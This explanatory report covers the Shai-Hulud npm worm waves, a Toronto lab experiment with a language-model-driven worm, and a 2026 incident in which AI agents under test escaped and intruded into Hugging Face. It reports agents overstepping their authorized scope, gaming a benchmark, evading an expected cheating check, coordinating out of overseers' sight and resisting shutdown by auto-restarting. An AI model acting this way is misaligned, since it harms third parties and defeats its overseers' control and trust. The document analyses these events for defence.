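A package's maintainer, the person or company in charge of it, must prove their identity to npm to publish a new version. Automated systems have often done this with an access token stored on the machine. Anyone who copies a token that needs no second proof of identity can publish under the maintainer's name from anywhere, and npm then delivers the new version to everyone who asks for the latest one. The NotPetya attackers had to break into a software supplier to gain the same ability.

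### The worm's cycle

The cycle begins when a developer, or a server that builds software automatically, installs an infected package. The install script starts the worm, which searches the machine for npm and GitHub tokens, cloud keys and other credentials, and sends them to the attackers. If it finds a token that can publish packages, the worm logs in to npm as that developer, adds itself to the developer's packages and publishes them as new versions, as CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes. The packages still work normally, and anyone who installs one starts the cycle again.

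*Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that only 23 percent of infections in the November 2025 wave were on developers' own machines. Many of the others were on build servers, which install packages constantly and often hold credentials for several systems.

Copies of the worm can also share credentials. In the November wave, a copy that found no GitHub login on its machine used one stolen from an earlier victim to upload its data. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, versions from 2026 could look up stolen GitHub tokens that other copies had posted publicly and use them to spread. Copies of Olympic Destroyer on different infection paths could not share credentials.

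### The two waves of 2025

GitHub learned of the worm on September 14, 2025, and removed more than 500 infected packages, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). CISA gives the same total. In *Shai-Hulud* (2025), ramimac reports that the attackers started with npm tokens leaked in an earlier attack on Nx, a set of developer tools. The malware in the Nx attack had used AI coding assistants on victims' machines to look for secrets.

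The second wave, on November 24, infected almost 500 packages by the first count, reported in CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before*. The security company DefendEdge later put the number at 796 in *Major Web Attacks*. The worm published what it stole in new public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. Wiz collected more than 30,000 of these repositories and traced them to over 12,000 machines.

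The number of exposed secrets depends heavily on what counts as one. Wiz found up to 400,000 different strings that looked like secrets, but could verify only about 10,000 (2.5 percent). More than half of those were short-lived login tokens, of which 25 still worked on December 1. That still left thousands of critical secrets at hundreds of companies. *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech*, by Entro, which sells protection for such credentials, linked the data to 1,195 organizations.

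### The waves of 2026 and who was behind them

The counts below for the first half of 2026 come from Unit 42. The August figures come from *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity. The autumn figures come from *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) and *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026).

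| Date in 2026 | Where the wave began | npm packages infected | Link to earlier waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 22 | A tool for the password manager Bitwarden | 1 | Named "The Third Coming"; a group called TeamPCP claimed it |
| April 29 | SAP's developer tools | 4 | Same custom code as April 22 |
| May 11 | TanStack, a set of web development tools | 169 | Same custom code as April 22 |
| May 19 | One maintainer's npm account | 323 | Attributed to TeamPCP |
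| June 1 | A Red Hat employee's GitHub account | At least 32 | Reused code; authors unknown |
| August 4 ("ChainDrop") | One maintainer's GitHub account | 444 | Reused code; authors unknown |
| Early September | Not established | 4 releases | Reused an already documented version |
| October 8 | Tensorlake, a cloud service for AI applications | 1 | Reused ChainDrop's code |

GitHub treats the two 2025 waves as one campaign in which the attackers adapted to defenses between waves. Unit 42 has good evidence that the same people wrote the April 22, April 29 and May 11 versions, because all three scramble text with the same homemade method. The name "The Third Coming" is much weaker evidence that these people were also behind the 2025 waves, since anyone can reuse a name.

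On May 12, the worm's full source code appeared on GitHub. GitHub took it down, but others already had copies. From then on, an attack that used the worm's code could have come from anyone with a copy. Unit 42 concludes that the June worm was derived from the published code but does not say who used it. Likhith describes ChainDrop as a heavily changed descendant of the November 2025 worm, while The Hacker News calls it a variant of the spring 2026 version. Both could be right if the spring version descended from the November one.

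The worm found in September had last appeared 111 days earlier, around the time of the May 19 wave. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reported that another worm struck npm and Python's registry, PyPI, at the same time in late September. That worm may be unrelated to Shai-Hulud.

### Spread without a flaw in the victim's machine

Installing an infected package is enough for Shai-Hulud to infect a computer, even a fully patched one, because the worm does not need an exploit. A company that always installs the newest version of a package is more exposed than one that updates slowly.

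Some waves began with a weakness other than a stolen credential. On May 11, the attackers got into TanStack's automated build process because it gave too much access to code submitted by strangers. Unit 42 calls this the first Shai-Hulud wave that did not start from a stolen credential, but Wiz reports that PostHog, an early victim of the November wave, traced its break-in to the same kind of mistake. In both cases the weakness was in one project's build setup, and the worm then used stolen tokens to spread to other publishers.

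ChainDrop shows how quickly this can cross company boundaries. The attackers published an infected version of keyv, a widely used data-storage package, at 09:35 UTC on August 4. Three minutes later the worm published an infected package belonging to someone else. By 10:39 it had also published infected versions of packages from the education company Ornikar, the delivery company Deliveroo, the photo-editing company Picsart and the AI software company OneReach. NotPetya could spread between companies only where they shared a network. A company's firewall does little against Shai-Hulud, because the company's own build servers fetch the infected package.

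Package counts make the spread look larger than it was, so the number of infected publishers is a better measure of how far the worm got. All 323 packages in the May 19 wave were published through one account, and Akeyless' *npm Just Killed the Skeleton Key* attributes them to a single token. That wave shows how many packages one token can give access to, but it is little evidence of how well the worm spreads by itself. In ChainDrop, the attackers published 11 packages themselves and the worm published the other 433, or 98 percent of the total. Those 433 belonged to little more than a dozen organizations and some individual publishers, with 141 belonging to one company, ServiceTitan.

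Download figures are misleading too. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a monthly total for all versions of the packages, but most of the infected versions were available for only hours.

### What decides whether a wave grows

Suppose machines install an infected package n times an hour, and the package stays available for h hours. Let p be the share of those installs in which the worm finds a token for a publisher it has not yet infected. Each infected publisher then leads, on average, to

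R = n × h × p

new ones. If there are 2,000 installs an hour, the package stays up for four hours, and one install in 2,000 exposes a useful token, R is 4 and the wave grows quickly. If npm removes the package after half an hour, R is 0.5 and the wave usually dies out. The threshold is 1, as it was for chains of stolen Windows credentials.

Real packages vary widely around this average. In November 2025, two packages caused over 60 percent of all infections. A wave can therefore stay small until the worm reaches a token for a very popular package, and then grow suddenly.

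Defenders can reduce h by removing packages. Waiting before installing new versions reduces n while an infected version is available, and keeping fewer usable tokens on machines reduces p. No wave appears to have ended because the worm ran out of publishers to infect. The large waves were limited mainly by how quickly people removed the packages.

### Removing the packages

Removing infected packages worked well against the peak of the November wave. PostHog, the software company Postman and npm took down the main ones between about 09:30 and 11:46 UTC on November 24, and new infections fell sharply that day.

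Infections continued for the next month, with 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data appearing each day, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*. More than 90 percent of these late infections came from one infected add-on for code editors. The add-on's registry had withdrawn the infected version and restored the previous one, but editors update only to a higher version number, so they kept the infected one. On December 24, the add-on's maintainers published a clean version with a higher number, and within five days the daily count had fallen to a handful. About 5 percent of the late infections came from local caches and companies' private copies of the npm registry, which still held packages that npm had deleted.

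Victims can also reinfect themselves. Some companies use their own published packages internally, so a rebuilt system may install the worm from them. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases where responders at the security company Sygnia found this.

npm also removed infected packages fairly quickly during the ChainDrop attack, but the worm spread faster. The first public alarm came 43 minutes after the infected version of keyv appeared, and npm withdrew that version after about 100 minutes. By then the worm was already using other publishers' tokens, and it kept publishing packages for another two hours.

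npm also scans new packages for malware, and after the first wave it blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. This has not been reliable. The four releases in September 2026 contained a version that researchers had already described, and they still got through.

### Revoking stolen tokens

In 2025, stolen credentials were revoked too late to slow the spread. A week after the November wave began, over 60 percent of the leaked npm tokens were still valid. By December 28, more than 90 percent no longer worked, and about a dozen were still valid. Only about half of the stolen cloud keys had been revoked by then, so hundreds still worked.

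The remaining tokens matter because attackers can save stolen tokens and start a new wave weeks or months later, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) points out. Other stolen credentials can also cause damage after the worm is gone. On December 25, the cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet reported that thieves had taken $7 million through a malicious update to its browser extension. In the November data, Wiz had found the company's GitHub token and its keys for publishing the extension. Trust Wallet later said it had "high confidence" that the theft was likely related to the worm.

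The 2026 versions made revoking stolen tokens riskier. On some machines, the May 11 version left a program that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files if it did not. Victims must therefore remove this program before they revoke the token, which gives the thieves more time to use it. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) gave the same warning about ChainDrop, but in the ChainDrop sample that Unit 42 examined, the code for installing the program never ran.

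npm took a much broader step on May 19, 2026, the day of the largest spring wave. It canceled every token of its current type that could publish without a second proof of identity, whether or not anyone had stolen it, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Some companies' automated publishing stopped until they had replaced their tokens. The reset made any stored-up tokens of this kind useless, but maintainers could create new ones, and npm plans to let such tokens publish until January 2027. ChainDrop probably spread with some of these new tokens.

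### Short-lived tokens

In September 2025, GitHub planned to limit the lifetime of publishing tokens to seven days, but the limit it introduced that November was 90 days, according to its *npm security update* (2025). Even a seven-day limit would not stop a worm that uses a token within minutes of finding it. Shorter lifetimes mainly prevent attackers from saving tokens for a later wave.

GitHub's stronger measure is trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a temporary credential that a project's build system obtains for a single run. This leaves no stored publishing token for a worm to steal. Attackers still got around it several times. On May 11, they copied the temporary credential from the memory of TanStack's build server. In June and August, they took over GitHub accounts, added the worm to the projects' source code, and let the projects' own release systems publish it. The infected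 packages carried valid certificates of origin because those systems had built them.

With trusted publishing, control of the GitHub project serves as the publishing credential. Trusted publishing may still slow a worm considerably. In ChainDrop, the attackers used the hijacked release systems only for the packages they published themselves, and the worm published the rest with stolen credentials. The worm contained a routine that could misuse trusted publishing automatically, but its author had written it for one project, and Unit 42 did not see it run. A scripted worm would need more such code for projects whose release systems work differently.

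### New rules for publishing and installing

Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to require a person to approve each new version with a second proof of identity before npm releases it. This would stop an attacker from publishing with a stolen token or a hijacked release system, unless the attacker could also approve the version. But maintainers have to choose to turn this on. Another rule took effect four days before ChainDrop. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that tokens that skip the second check can no longer add maintainers or create more tokens. That makes it harder for a thief to take over an account, but it did not stop ChainDrop from publishing.

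GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm's installer would turn off install scripts by default. These scripts started 99 percent of the infections in November 2025, so the change should greatly reduce the number of machines that run the worm immediately. But it doesn't remove the worm from the package. The worm that hit npm and PyPI in late September 2026 didn't need an install script, because it ran only when someone ran the infected code. Tensorlake's infected package still used an install script in October, probably because many machines still allowed them.

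A waiting period may be the most effective of the new measures, because it works however the worm got into the package. Since July 2026, GitHub's automatic update service has waited three days before proposing a new version. A company that waited that long before every install would have avoided most of the infected versions, because npm usually removed them within hours. The wait works only if someone finds the malware within the three days, but security companies scan new packages themselves, and StepSecurity flagged ChainDrop's packages within minutes. Because waiting would also delay patches, GitHub's service still proposes security updates immediately.

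The August wave was almost as large as the first one eleven months earlier, so the rules in force by then had not contained the worm. The known outbreaks in September and October were much smaller, at four releases and one package. The newer rules might be starting to work, but April's outbreaks were equally small and much larger ones followed in May.

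## The 2026 Toronto experiment: a worm driven by a language model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine. This lets it change its methods without its author's help, whereas Shai-Hulud changed between waves because people rewrote it. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, ran the worm only on an isolated network of virtual machines and has not released the code or named the model.

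### How the worm works

The worm runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use. The researchers chose a 2025 model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, and did not retrain it. A model this small makes many mistakes by itself. It repeats attacks that have already failed, writes faulty code, and may lose track of a password before it needs it. The researchers therefore surrounded the model with software that keeps notes, handles routine steps such as opening a remote session, and looks up published information about flaws.

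This software also takes each copy of the worm through a fixed sequence of steps: finding machines on the network, examining one, getting in, gaining administrator rights and installing another copy there. The model decides which weakness to try and how, and it can try something else if an attempt fails, so the worm is only partly scripted.

The target network had 33 machines: 25 running Linux, four running Windows, and four imitating small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each. Some were published software flaws, including the one EternalBlue exploits. Others were mistakes in custom programs or settings, such as a service that required no login, and several were reused or default passwords. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, starting with one copy of the worm on an attacker's machine.

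| Stage | Average machines per run, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| The worm correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 |
| It gained administrator control | 23.1 |
| It started a new copy there | 20.4 |

The paper calls the machines in the second row "exploited", but "taken over" is clearer because the count includes every machine where the worm gained administrator control, even by using a password. The paper gives their share as 73.8 percent of the network, which is 23.1 divided by 31.3, but they make up 70 percent of all 33 machines. Runs varied widely, and the diagrams of the worm's spread show between 12 and 27 compromised machines.

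The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of requests to the language model. The rebuilt NotPetya took over a network about three times as large in less than an hour.

The number of infected machines at first rose in a roughly straight line, whereas the epidemic equation predicts exponential growth. One likely reason is that the easiest machines were infected first, so new copies faced harder targets. Limited computing power may be another. The researchers ran all 15 experiments at once, using a shared pool of 30 GPUs to answer the copies' requests. The pool could handle about ten requests at a time for each experiment, so once an experiment had more than about ten active copies, further copies could do little to speed up the spread.

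### How the copies used passwords

When a copy found a password, it saved the password to a store that all the other copies could read. A copy elsewhere in the network could use it moments later, which Olympic Destroyer's separate copies could not do.

Guan and colleagues trace one attack. A copy of the worm first tried to log in to a machine with 260 credentials the worm had collected, but all of them failed. It then got in through a mistake in the machine's web application and found a file of weakly encrypted passwords for three other machines. It gained full control by editing a backup script, and did not try to decrypt the passwords during that attack. As with NotPetya, a software weakness let the worm into a machine that held credentials for others.

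The agent tried all 260 credentials, so it was no more selective than Olympic Destroyer, which was programmed to try its whole list. An agent that considered which accounts were likely to exist on that machine might have made far fewer attempts. The number of attempts matters to defenders because systematic reuse of credentials across machines is one of the traces the researchers suggest watching for.

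### Why password attacks often failed

The researchers sorted the 33 machines into five categories by type of attack and averaged the success rates of the machines in each.

| Category | Machines | Weakness identified | Taken over once identified | Taken over, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential attacks | 2 | 81.2% | 34.4% | 27.9% |
| Attacks on network services | 10 | 87.1% | 63.1% | 55.2% |
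| Attacks on web applications | 14 | 73.5% | 48.5% | 39.1% |
| Gaining administrator rights on Linux | 4 | 94.1% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| Gaining administrator rights on Windows | 3 | 76.5% | 33.7% | 24.8% |

The worm usually recognized that a machine was vulnerable to a reused password, but it could take over the machine only if it had already found that password elsewhere. Guan and colleagues call credential attacks "inherently hit-or-miss" for this reason.

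The low rate understates how useful passwords were, because an attempt made before the worm had found the right password counts as a failure, even though the worm could try again later. Over the seven days, it took over one of the two machines in this category in 11 of the 15 runs and the other in nine. The combined rate was 67 percent, close to the 70 percent average for the whole network.

Two machines are also too few for a reliable comparison. Three machines in the Linux category required a password from elsewhere too. Across all five, the paper's host tables give 58 takeovers in 154 attempts, or 38 percent, compared with 33 percent for the other 28 machines. The gap between 34 and 63 percent is therefore weak evidence that stolen passwords work less well than exploits.

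### How many infections used credentials

The published data do not show how many infections used credentials. The paper has a diagram of each run, with a label for how the worm took over each machine, but a given machine always has the same label. So the labels seem to show the weakness the researchers planted, which may differ from the route the worm took.

In two of the runs, the worm took over a machine labeled "Cred reuse" without having taken over any of the three machines that the researchers name as sources of the reused passwords. It may have read the passwords on those machines without gaining full control of them, found the passwords somewhere else, or got in another way.

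The host tables list the intended way into each machine and how often the worm took over that machine, so readers can count takeovers by planted route.

| Planted way in | Machines | Takeovers in 15 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password collected on another machine | 5 | 58 | 17% |
| Login supplied by the researchers | 3 | 28 | 8% |
| Weak, default or built-in credential on the machine itself | 3 | 35 | 10% |
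| Published software flaw | 10 | 106 | 31% |
| Mistake in a custom program or in settings | 12 | 110 | 33% |

By this count, 121 of the 337 takeovers (36 percent) began with a credential of some kind and 216 with a flaw or a mistake. Only the 58 in the first row correspond to the way NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer spread, with credentials from one machine opening the next. (The total is nine short of the 346 takeovers the paper reports elsewhere, and the researchers do not explain the difference.)

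Many takeovers required both kinds of weakness. In 38 of the 58, the collected password was meant to give the worm only an ordinary account, and the worm then needed a Linux flaw to become an administrator. In 16 other cases, the worm was meant to get in through a programming mistake and then use a reused password to gain full control. The planted route relied on collected passwords alone in 20 takeovers, or 6 percent.

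These shares mostly reflect how the researchers built the network. Five of the 33 machines, or 15 percent, required a password from elsewhere, and they account for 17 percent of the takeovers. To test whether a reasoning agent prefers credentials, the researchers would have had to put both routes on the same machine, record which one the worm chose, and run a scripted worm on the same network for comparison.

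According to the tables, patching every published flaw would have removed the planted route to full control on 15 machines and left it on 18. Those 18 account for 178 of the takeovers, or 53 percent. On five of the other 15, the worm could still have got in with limited rights, which the researchers note are often enough to run a copy of the worm. Eleven of the 18 were open because of programming mistakes or bad settings, so stolen credentials were not the only way into a fully patched machine.

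### The run with leaked administrator passwords

The researchers left one run out of their results because they had accidentally packed a configuration file with the worm's code. The file contained the management passwords for the whole network. The worm found the passwords and shared them among its copies, and the number of infected machines rose rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second outbreak by sharing them again.

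The model was the same as in the other runs, but the login graph was different. The worm had passwords that opened every machine, so it could reach the entire network from wherever it started. Logging in as an administrator also requires much less technical work than exploiting a weakness. In the ordinary runs, about two-thirds of failures after the worm had identified the right weakness came from errors in carrying out the attack, such as faulty code or wrong tool settings.

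The second outbreak also shows why responders need to change stolen passwords as well as remove the worm. If the management passwords had stopped working at hour 80, the surviving copy would have had to go back to finding a weakness on each machine.

This was a single accidental run, and the worm got the passwords along with its own code instead of stealing them from an infected machine. Still, the run is the closest the experiment came to the situation at a company where an administrator with wide access has left a session open on an infected machine.

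### A different flaw for each machine

The ordinary runs show a second way around depletion. The researchers planted each published flaw on only one machine, so a worm with a single exploit could have used it on only that machine. WannaCry's exploit, for example, would have worked only on the Windows Server 2008 machine. The Toronto worm compromised an average of 23 machines because it could use a different weakness on each.

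For such a worm, the pool consists of every reachable machine with at least one flaw it can exploit. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and 3 percent of them lack the patch for each of k different flaws. If a machine that lacks one patch is no more likely than any other to lack the next, the share of machines with at least one of the flaws is

1 − 0.97^k

| Flaws the worm can exploit | Machines it can enter, out of 1,000 |
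|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 263 |
| 50 | 782 |

The real numbers would be lower, because machines that miss one patch tend to miss others too. But a company could have 97 percent of its machines patched against each flaw and still have many more than 30 machines open to a worm that can exploit 50 flaws.

A scripted worm could also carry 50 exploits, but someone would have to write and test them all in advance, and the list would be out of date as soon as new flaws appeared. The Toronto worm prepares its attack when it finds a machine, and it can look up flaws that were unknown when its model was trained. It can still run out of vulnerable machines, but the pool is larger, and it grows when someone publishes a new flaw and shrinks as companies install the patch.

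The researchers tested this with three flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts (61.2 percent), compared with 32 percent of attempts on the other 30 machines, so its lack of prior knowledge evidently did not hinder it much. For two of the new flaws, a single document with public instructions was enough. The worm did not have to discover any flaws itself, and the researchers did not design it to.

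The 61.2 percent success rate reflects reused passwords as well as exploits. Two of the three flaws only let someone who already has an ordinary account on a Linux machine become its administrator, and the planted way to get that account was a reused password. Those two machines accounted for 28 of the 41 successes, so most successes combined a credential with a new flaw. On the third machine, which the worm could enter through the new flaw alone, it succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts, or 48 percent.

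Guan and colleagues warn that such a worm could use new flaws faster than most organizations can patch them. They note that attackers were exploiting one of the three within ten hours of its disclosure. But their worm took five days to reach half of a small network. A company that patched within a day or two would probably have fixed the flaws on most of its machines before the worm reached them, though a faster model would leave less time to patch.

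### A network built to be vulnerable

The experiment does not show that the worm would spread through a well-patched network. Every machine had at least one weakness and could contact every other machine. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or security team. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

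That task could be much harder. The worm needed about three attempts per takeover even though every machine was vulnerable. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm could not tell which, it would have needed about 30. The model was also prone to false leads. In 76 of the 169 attempts in which it failed to identify the weakness, it had invented common web flaws that the machine did not have. On a secure machine every lead is false, and each one takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice the worm.

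A firewall between departments would have hindered both methods of spreading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can go unnoticed, and notes that network segmentation, revoked credentials and patches still block its routes. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a separate test of AI self-replication shared a weakness with the Toronto experiment because its researchers also pointed their models at deliberately vulnerable systems.

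In one respect, stolen credentials were probably less dangerous on the Toronto network than they would be on a real company's. The published list of machines includes no domain controller, and the network lacked a real company's ordinary traffic, so presumably no administrators were logging in and leaving sessions open. In the network Powell studied, such sessions accounted for almost all of the average reach. The passwords planted in Toronto opened only a few particular machines.

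Running for longer would also help a worm in a company with daily logins. In two runs, the worm set its copies to restart automatically if someone shut them down, without being told to. A copy that survives this way could wait for an administrator to log in.

Unlike a scripted worm, a worm of this kind needs somewhere to run its language model. Five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU servers, but in the main runs the computing power came from the researchers' shared pool. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm started with administrator access and set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. Copies on ordinary machines must send their requests to a GPU elsewhere, so the worm would have difficulty operating in a company that has no GPUs and whose firewall blocks connections to outside ones.

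This limit may weaken as models get smaller. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic estimate that worms able to run on networks of cheap consumer devices, such as TV boxes, may be only months away, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). They expect such a worm to take days to copy itself, and call the estimate rough because they based it on one type of device and one past network of hijacked machines.

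## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by AI agents under test

The Toronto team kept its worm on an isolated network. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents in an environment that it had also tried to isolate. The agents got out and entered the production systems (the ones that run the live service) of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, studied the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best source on the agents' motives. But OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details,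 and the investigators relied on other AI agents to read most of the data.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can attack a program through a specified flaw. To pass, the agent must retrieve hidden data called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

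Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave notes for one another in a service that supplied them all with software. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed on this improvised message board were among the unsolved 198. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

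The agents soon worked out how to compute the flags without attacking anything. They did not simply submit them, because they expected a second check in which the record of their work would be examined for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past that check, though OpenAI had not set one up.

Hugging Face, which could not see most of this, thought the agents wanted to steal the answers, according to its later timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The two explanations overlap. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI classified the agents and METR did not check the results closely, so the exact figures matter less than the overlap.

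The agents, not a person, chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI set the tasks and instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw. On July 9, one agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records from a similar test, and asked on the message board whether anyone had a login. Other agents began looking for one, and some later coordinated the attack by giving out assignments.

Many agents recognized that this was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one that refused to take part, but over 90 percent of the agents already established on the board joined in. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its review found that training had also sometimes rewarded cheating, which made further cheating more likely.

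### The sequence of the intrusion

The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in software that supported the test environment. The table lists what they did next, based mostly on OpenAI's account. A "worker" is one of the isolated compartments in which Hugging Face processes datasets, and a cluster is a group of machines managed as one system. Times are in UTC.

| July 2026 | What the agents did | Means | What the accounts leave out |
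|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Took control of another organization's test application on the cloud service Modal, and used it as a base | Software flaw | Whether they also needed a key that an agent had shared |
| 9 | Used a stranger's online storage account to hold tools and, later, stolen data | Credential found on the internet | The name of the storage service |
| 10 | Collected 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens from a public dataset | Found credentials | Whose tokens they were and how they became public |
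| 11, 04:38 | Used a specially made dataset to get internal files from a worker, including production credentials | Software flaw | Which account they used to upload the dataset |
| 11, 16:07 | Ran their own commands on a worker, and eventually on 41 | A second software flaw | Whether Hugging Face had known of either flaw |
| 11, later | Took full control of a machine that hosted workers | Apparently permissions the worker already had | How many machines (OpenAI gives "at least one") |
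| 12, about 00:00 | Gained administrator-level access to a cluster | Stolen credential | What they could change there, since OpenAI also calls this access read-only |
| 12 | Downloaded a private 731-megabyte file of test material | Credential forged with a stolen signing key | Whether the file helped any agent with its task |
| 12–13 | Joined Hugging Face's private network and copied four code repositories | Stolen credentials | What the repositories contained |
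| 13 | Changed code in a private repository and started an automated run | Stolen credential | Who withdrew the change before it went live |

The agents went from their first command on a worker to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and 13. Of these, 7,677 (44 percent) took place on July 11, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and that the agents only simulated the destructive cloud commands.

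The intrusion got far but did little damage to customers. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to the tests. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

### Whether they broke in or logged in

The popular summary that the agents "logged in" rather than broke in describes most of what they did once they were inside. Of the seven steps in the table that took place in Hugging Face's own systems, four relied on stolen or forged credentials, and all four came after the agents had control of a worker.

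The private network is the clearest example. Its supplier, Tailscale (2026), reports that the agents read a store of 136 secrets, one of which was a reusable key for adding machines to the network. They used it to connect 181 machines, each with the access Hugging Face gives its automated testing machines. Tailscale found no flaw in its own product, and the network accepted the key as it would have from an employee. (The 181 were machines the agents connected from outside, so the number does not mean that they took over 181 of Hugging Face's.)

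Tailscale has an interest in clearing its product, but OpenAI also says the agents entered the network with a stolen key. The two companies' accounts differ on timing. Tailscale says the agents used the key "over several days", while OpenAI says it was stolen on the evening of July 11, less than two days before Hugging Face shut the agents out.

The summary is wrong about how the agents got in. The 14 tokens they found belonged to ordinary users, who can upload datasets but cannot run commands on Hugging Face's machines or read its production credentials. The agents had to exploit one flaw to obtain the first production credential and another to run commands on a worker. They had also exploited flaws to leave OpenAI's test environment and to set up their base at Modal.

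SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that credentials and machine identities turn "a foothold into a breach". The rebuilt NotPetya followed the same pattern in its first live test, but in that case Trafigura could have installed an existing patch. No account mentions a patch that Hugging Face had neglected to install, and the agents discovered its flaws during the attack.

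Two of the steps don't fit either description well. To take over the machine that hosted workers, the agents apparently used permissions that Hugging Face had given a worker, so there may have been no flaw to fix and no password to change. For the large test file, they used a stolen signing key to make a credential that Hugging Face had never issued, and its servers accepted it because the signature was genuine.

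Tailscale recommends replacing long-lived keys with an alternative it sells, short-lived credentials that a machine obtains by proving its identity to the cloud provider. These would have made it much harder to connect outside machines to the private network, but would not have kept the agents out of the workers. Tailscale acknowledges that the agents had full control of a machine before they found its key.

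### How Hugging Face and OpenAI ended it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The agents entered its production systems on a Saturday. The company does not give the time of the first alert, but it has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests a delay over the weekend.

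The attack had already weakened considerably. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. The remaining agents went on to join the private network and copy the code repositories.

On July 13, Hugging Face locked the agents out and asked Modal to cut off their base. It revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, closed the flaws in its dataset processing, and rebuilt the machines the agents had controlled. The agents' records show that as they lost access, one reported on the message board that a token had become invalid, and another mistook an error for an overloaded server and decided to wait. The agents had been sharing credentials on the board, so revoking one cut off every agent that relied on it. But revocation alone might not have kept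 them out while the flaws were still open.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents earlier. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the agents' message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, after the software service crashed, they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential the agents had misused, and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again within minutes of midnight on July 8.

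OpenAI did not learn that it was responsible until July 20. An alert on July 19 had led it to investigate agents that were attacking its own systems and to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company to have them replaced. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model.

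In those July 19 attacks, agents running on another unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable part of the software service. They used it to create a new administrator credential. Revoking the earlier agents' credentials one by one would not have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key could make more. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems.

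### Whether the agents copied themselves

Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm of 1988, "also an experiment that escaped the lab." One difference is that the Morris worm copied itself, while neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reports that these agents copied themselves, so the intrusion was not a worm outbreak.

The agents moved laterally through Hugging Face while the models that controlled them kept running on OpenAI's computers. The agents installed a small script on the workers. It checked for new instructions every five seconds, carried them out and sent back the results. The script contained no language model and could not plan an attack. If OpenAI had shut down all the agents, the scripts would have kept checking but received no new instructions.

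Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure describes the agents' command-and-control, the channels through which they sent instructions, as "self-migrating." The term sounds more like a description of a worm, but it does not refer to the agents themselves.

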